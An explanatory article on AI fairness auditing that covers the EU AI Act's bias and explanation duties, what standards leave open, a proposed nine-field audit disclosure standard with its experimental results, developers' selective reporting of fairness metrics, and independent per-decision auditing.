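The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine the training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Providers must also give organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

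None of these duties specifies a fairness metric, a tolerance or an attribution method. A provider could meet the duty on bias with either equalised odds or demographic parity, if it could defend the choice. SHAP scores alone would probably not satisfy a request for an explanation, because they describe the model's output but not how the organisation used it.

Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and recruitment. A company should check the current consolidated text of the Act before citing either date.

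### What standards and guidance leave open

Technical standards also leave most of the choice to the user. The international report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), on bias in AI systems, describes several metrics, including equalised odds and demographic parity, without ranking them. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and document the results, and to explain and validate their models. The UK government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy, and presents bias audits as one technique among several.

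This flexibility is reasonable because a hospital and a lender need different tests. But it means that an organisation can follow the NIST framework without establishing how its model treats people. Two lenders could follow the same guidance and reach opposite conclusions about the same decisions.

Some guidance recommends particular tools. The World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, such as official toolkits and frameworks, in *Risky Analysis* (2023). More than a third mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule. The group objects that such guidance can present these methods as general solutions without explaining their limits or checking that they suit the purpose. The four-fifths rule, for example, has no obvious relevance to healthcare or policing.

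The count should be interpreted carefully, because a document that only mentions SHAP may do no harm, and SHAP is a sound choice for some purposes. The criticism is strongest for guidance that treats running the tool as evidence in itself. If a checklist covers only whether a lender has used SHAP, the lender could pass with scores calculated against any background data, including data that reversed the sign of an input's score. Asking the lender to state and justify its background data would largely fix this.

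### Nine things an audit should disclose

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes a nine-field Audit Disclosure Standard for audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one.

| Field | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method it could have recommended |
| 2. Criterion and margin | The selection rule, the accuracy it required and how it broke ties |
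| 3. Equivalence class | Which methods produced identical predictions |
| 4. Seed floor | How much the result changes when only the random seed changes |
| 5. Realised availability | How many people's race, sex or other labels were available |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether some groups' labels were missing more often |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex together |
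| 8. Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside overall accuracy |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which group that is, and how often it changes |

Each field addresses a possible misreading, and Tomar demonstrated several of them on four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. Each audit compared five methods, including ordinary training with no fairness adjustment. The audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods, compared with 53.8% when all the labels were present and Tomar reran the audit with a different seed. The first figure alone could therefore be misread as evidence that missing labels make audits unreliable.

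Hiding every label raised the rate to 60.2%. But three of the five methods then produced identical models, and the audit chose among them in alphabetical order. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell to 43.7%.

Threshold optimisation gives groups different cut-offs to equalise their error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap for race or sex, it made things worse on some measure for combinations of the two. The same happened in 55.0% of comparable cases with ordinary models that differed only in their seed. But only 1.7% of the threshold-optimisation cases met the audit's accuracy requirement. Among those, the rate was 61.7% (interval 53.5% to 70.1%), which can't be distinguished from 55.0%.

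The method also cut accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. An auditor who reported only that the gap had shrunk would miss that the model had become worse for people in general, which Tomar calls levelling down. One raw figure held up in part, because the worst-served group changed in 73.4% of the flagged cases, against 58.4% when only the seed changed.

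Tomar acknowledges a weakness in the seed comparison. Changing the seed also changed which people were in the data, whereas hiding labels did not. The 53.8% therefore includes sampling variation, and a stricter baseline would be lower, perhaps below some of the rates for missing labels. Tomar also kept all the race and sex labels for measuring the results. A real auditor with missing labels may be unable to calculate the groups' rates properly, and the experiment doesn't measure that problem. No one has tested whether the nine fields help regulators or buyers understand audits better.

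Still, most of the fields take little work to fill in. Tomar estimates that they need one rerun with a different seed, a record of the missing labels, and existing metrics calculated for more groups. Local Law 144 already requires something close to three of them, including the number of people in unknown categories. The first field would need adapting for an audit of one finished model, where the auditor could list every metric, library and group definition tried instead of the candidate methods.

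### Choosing the favourable result

Such a list matters because a developer who is free to choose the test can run several and publish the best result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. A developer can either keep one metric and add or remove protected attributes, or search for a metric that makes the model look fair. The paper demonstrates both practices on real datasets and argues that safeguards against p-hacking can be used against the first, but that safeguards against the second are still at an early stage.

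The lender with three ethnic groups could report 0.85 from AIF360 and leave out 0.72 from Fairlearn, or report on sex and leave out ethnicity. A company selling a language model could choose among bias tests that don't rank models consistently. Developers can also manipulate explanations, so a plausible list of reasons isn't evidence by itself.

Fixing the metric doesn't prevent selection if the developer can still choose the data. Suppose a model's true ratio is 0.75, and random variation gives it a 20% chance of reaching 0.80 in any one quarter. A developer who tests five separate quarters and publishes the best has a

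1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

chance of reporting a pass. The developer would need to fix the dates, the groups, the metric, the tolerance and the tool's settings before seeing any results, and ideally lodge the plan with someone outside the company.

A plan fixed in advance can turn out to be bad. A group may be too small to measure, or a new use of the model may make a different error more serious. Forbidding changes would then lock in a useless test. A better rule is to allow changes but publish both the planned result and the new one, with the reason for the change. New York treats small categories in much the same way. The auditor can drop a ratio, but the employer must publish the figures behind it.

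Independent testing addresses a different weakness, the developer's interest in the result. Under New York's rule, an auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, be employed by the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a material financial interest in either. But in the rule's own example, the vendor supplies the data, and an independent auditor who receives incomplete records will still calculate the wrong ratio. Auditors who collect their own data or inspect the company's systems can check for this, but they need more time, money and access to confidential information. An annual audit may also be out of date if the developer changes the model the following month.

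Independent auditors could examine single decisions as well as group ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) argues that a rejected candidate or a human reviewer needs to know which decisions were unfair, and a group ratio can't show this. Barach's method changes a candidate's protected attributes and close proxies to those of an advantaged group and reruns the model. It needs two queries per decision and no access to the model's code. On US census income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people those attributes had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership.

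That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Barach defines a harmed person as one whose decision changes in the same test, so it shows only that the method detects what it was designed to detect. The auditor still has to decide which inputs count as proxies, and census incomes are only a stand-in for hiring decisions. But query access is a modest request, and it would let an outsider check a claim like the lender's 84% without relying on anyone's SHAP scores.

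A developer that can't afford an outside audit can at least publish the counts for each group. A reader can calculate any library's selection-rate ratio from the numbers of applicants and approvals, and the error rates from the four cells of the confusion matrix, so the developer's choice of library matters much less. Publishing the counts costs almost nothing, although very small groups may need protection because the figures could reveal what happened to an individual.
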